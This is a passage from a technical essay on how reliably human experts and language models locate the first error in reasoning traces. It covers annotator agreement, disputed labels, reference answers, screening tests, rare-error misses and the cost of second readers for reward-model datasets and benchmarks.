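| MATH | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH | 47.8% | 80.1% |

Experts have to name the same step to agree on a flawed solution, so some of the difference between the columns is inevitable. The percentages cover only the solutions that Zheng and colleagues kept. They discarded roughly 30% for lack of agreement, and with those included, the first three experts agreed on about 46% of all solutions.

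Other projects also found less agreement on harder material. Liang and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa, a related statistic that can handle more than two labelers, to measure agreement on whether an answer was correct. It was 0.87 for simple questions and 0.76 for challenging ones. *TRAJDEBUG* asked annotators to find the decisive error in an agent's work, and reports agreement of 0.91 for one set of traces and 0.674 for another with longer traces and more code. *CodeTracer* reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.73 for a similar task, based on a random 15% of its traces that two people labeled.

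### What to do with disputed cases

Discarding disputed solutions keeps doubtful labels out of the answer key, but it makes the benchmark easier, because errors that experts disagree about are probably hard for automatic graders too. Suppose a project discards 30% of its solutions, and a grader is right on 80% of the solutions kept and 50% of those discarded. The grader scores 80% on the benchmark but would score 71% on the full set.

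*The Answer Is Not the Argument* allows a small check of this effect. Its final labels combine marks from physicists and two debating language models. Eight other models looked for the first error without seeing the correct answer, and on average they identified the exact step in 26% of flawed traces. They averaged 38% on the 19 traces where the physicists, the debating models and the final label all agreed on the step.

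Discarding disputed cases can also bias an error rate. In ProcessBench, experts disagreed more often about flawed solutions, so the discarded solutions are probably more likely to contain errors than the ones kept.

A project can instead have someone settle each dispute. In the physics study, the lead author did this without knowing whether people or models had proposed each label. This kept the hard cases in the benchmark, but many of their labels depend on one person's judgment, including 16 of the 24 labels for errors in traces that reached the right answer.

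Another option is to accept any mark within one step of the label, since two neighboring steps can both be defensible, but this makes lucky guesses more likely. After correcting for chance, the physics team found that the more lenient rule raised the models' average score only from 0.199 to 0.201.

### Reference solutions and final answers

Labelers on ProcessBench and on DeepMind's project had reference solutions, while PRM800K's labelers had only the final answers. Lightman and colleagues provided those answers because knowing the answer sometimes helps labelers correct their own misunderstandings. A reference solution may bias labelers toward one approach, but that risk is probably smaller for grade-school problems, which can be solved in fewer ways.

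Reference answers can be wrong. The physics team closely reviewed 99 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test set, and judged 16 of the reference answers incorrect or physically unsound. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* also tested seven language models with a false answer key that matched each trace's own wrong answer. They flagged flawed traces 66 percentage points less often than when they had the true answer. In 177 cases, a model had located the first error exactly without any key. The models passed the trace in 98 of these cases when given the false answer, compared with two when given the true one.

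Even a correct reference answer can lead a labeler to mark the wrong step. When models had the true answer, the share of flawed traces they missed fell from 38% to 17%, but the share they marked too late rose from 21% to 35%. They may have been working backward from the conclusion. If people do the same, they will mark errors too late, as happened on section 11.

Models marked first errors most accurately when they gave a verdict, then saw the answer and could revise. They located 42% of first errors exactly, compared with 38% when they had the answer from the start. A labeling tool could easily use the same order, although people may not benefit as the models did.

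### Screening tests and hidden controls

Uesato and colleagues screened candidate labelers with four solutions on which three of the researchers had agreed about the first major mistake. Candidates had to get at least three right, and 21 of 91 did. For phase 2 of PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues screened with 30 questions and required 75% agreement with the researchers' labels.

A longer test is much better at excluding poor labelers. Someone who is right half the time has a 31% chance of getting at least three of four questions right, but only a 0.3% chance of getting at least 23 of 30. Someone who is right 80% of the time has an 82% chance of passing the shorter test and a 76% chance of passing the longer one.

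Labelers can become careless after they pass, so Lightman and colleagues also hid 10 to 20 control questions in each of the ten rounds of phase 2. They removed labelers whose work had declined too much and based teaching material on common mistakes. A score on 20 questions has a standard error of about 9 percentage points for someone who is right 80% of the time, so a project should combine scores from several rounds before it removes anyone for a small decline.

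Duplicate labels are another check. Uesato and colleagues had a second person label 20% of their training problems. Liang and colleagues excluded annotators whose accuracy against the final, reviewed labels was below 90%. He and colleagues gave some material to more than one group of annotators and asked for revisions if the labels were not consistent enough.

All these checks work best for clear errors. A solution on which three researchers agree makes a good test question partly because its mistake is easy to see, so a labeler could get every test question right and still miss subtle errors.

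### Rare errors may be easier to miss

People who search images miss more targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) cites an experiment in which the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% as the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%. Dewis, Hout and colleagues studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of images, and attributed most of the misses to wandering attention (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, 2026).

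Grading reasoning takes much longer than looking at an image and requires different skills, so the effect may not carry over. If it does, labelers will catch a smaller share of errors as models improve, and they will be least reliable on random samples from strong models.

One remedy is to add cases with known targets. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had people look for a letter that appeared in 10% of 250 images. Adding 50 images that contained the letter, with feedback after each, helped people find more of the original targets without raising more false alarms. In a second experiment with two kinds of target, people improved most at finding the kind that appeared more often in the added images. By analogy, planting arithmetic slips might not help a labeler notice a missing case in a proof.

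Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, found less benefit in a laboratory simulation. With the workload held equal, they compared having two people search each image with having one person search it along with many added images that contained targets. The added images raised the share with targets from 4% to 44%. In the more realistic of their two experiments, people found more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms, and they were not clearly better at telling images with targets from those without. A few hidden control questions would change the frequency of errors far less than the added images changed the frequency of targets.

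Radiologists have also studied *satisfaction of search*, the tendency to miss further abnormalities after finding one. It can't affect someone who stops at the first error, but it might affect full labeling and designs where people read past that error. *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* (2021) describes an early test where radiologists spent as long on images with several abnormalities as on images with one, which suggests they weren't stopping early. *Satisfaction of search* (2026), however, links missed second targets to ending the search too soon. If early stopping is also a problem in grading, requiring a verdict on every section should help.

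### Three readings of one trace or one reading of three

A second or third reader can catch errors that the first missed. If three independent readers each have an 80% chance of catching a given error, at least two of them catch it with probability

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

The project pays for three readings, which could have covered three traces once. It can save some of that cost by calling in the third reader only when the first two disagree. The chance that two readers mark the error is still 89.6%, because a third reading can't overturn two matching labels. In the example with errors in sections 5 and 11, the first two readers disagree 33% of the time, so the average is 2.33 readings per trace. The table shows what 300 readings would buy:

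| Design | Traces labeled | Labels on the true first error | Share wrong or unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader | 300 | 240 | 20% |
| Two readers, and a third if they disagree | 129 | 115 | 10% |
| Three readers | 100 | 90 | 10% |

Majority voting wastes some information. Missing an error can only move a reader's mark later, so if one reader marks section 5 and two mark section 11, the lone reader may well be right. A reviewer can check the earliest mark first and, if it is correct, ignore the others. With two readers, there is a 96% chance that at least one marks section 5, so two readers and a competent reviewer could do better than a majority vote of three readers.

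These calculations assume that each reader's misses are independent, but some errors are hard for everyone. Suppose a quarter of errors are hard, and each reader has a 40% chance of catching a hard error and a 93.3% chance of catching any other. Each reader still catches 80% of errors on average. A majority of three readers catches 35% of the hard errors, fewer than the 40% one reader catches alone. Overall, the majority catches 83% of errors instead of the 89.6% expected if misses were independent, so the two extra readings add only three percentage points.

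The disagreements in ProcessBench suggest that some solutions are harder to label than others. If every expert independently had a 76% chance of naming the right step in every flawed Omni-MATH solution, that would reproduce the 47.8% in the table, but only about 10% of those solutions would fail to get three matching labels from five experts. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% across all four problem sets, including the easier ones.

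In image searches, too, two people tended to miss the same rare targets, according to earlier work cited by Chen and Howe. Becker and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed, since one study found that a second reader helps and another found that it doesn't.

Readers with different training or aids are less likely to miss the same errors. A project could give only one reader the reference solution, or use a language model as the second reader. In the physics study, when people and models both marked an error, they chose the same step only 51% of the time, so each may catch errors that the other misses. People should make their own marks before they see the model's, so that the two readings are independent. *TRAJDEBUG* used models to propose labels and measured how often the final human labels matched, in case the proposals had swayed the annotators.

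For training a PRM, money is usually better spent on reading more traces once than on reading the same traces twice. New traces add new problems and new kinds of errors, and training can tolerate some wrong labels. In Jia and colleagues' simulation, the ProcessBench score fell by only about two points when up to a fifth of the traces marked correct had wrong labels. However, those wrong labels were spread at random. If labelers consistently miss certain kinds of errors, a PRM may learn to miss them too.

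Second readers are easier to justify for a benchmark. If 20% of the labels on flawed solutions are wrong, a perfect grader scores only 80% on them, and a grader that makes the same mistakes as the labelers can score higher.

When estimating an error rate, having a second person read some of the traces helps show how many errors the first reader missed. Suppose two people independently read the same 200 random traces. After a reviewer removes false alarms, each has found errors in 40 traces, and 32 of these are the same. The second reader caught 32 of the first reader's 40, or 80%. If the first reader also catches 80%, the true number of flawed traces is about 40 ÷ 0.8, or 50. Having one person read more traces would make the estimated error rate more precise, but it would still be about 20% too low. Even 50 is probably an underestimate, because shared blind spots increase the overlap between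 the two readers.
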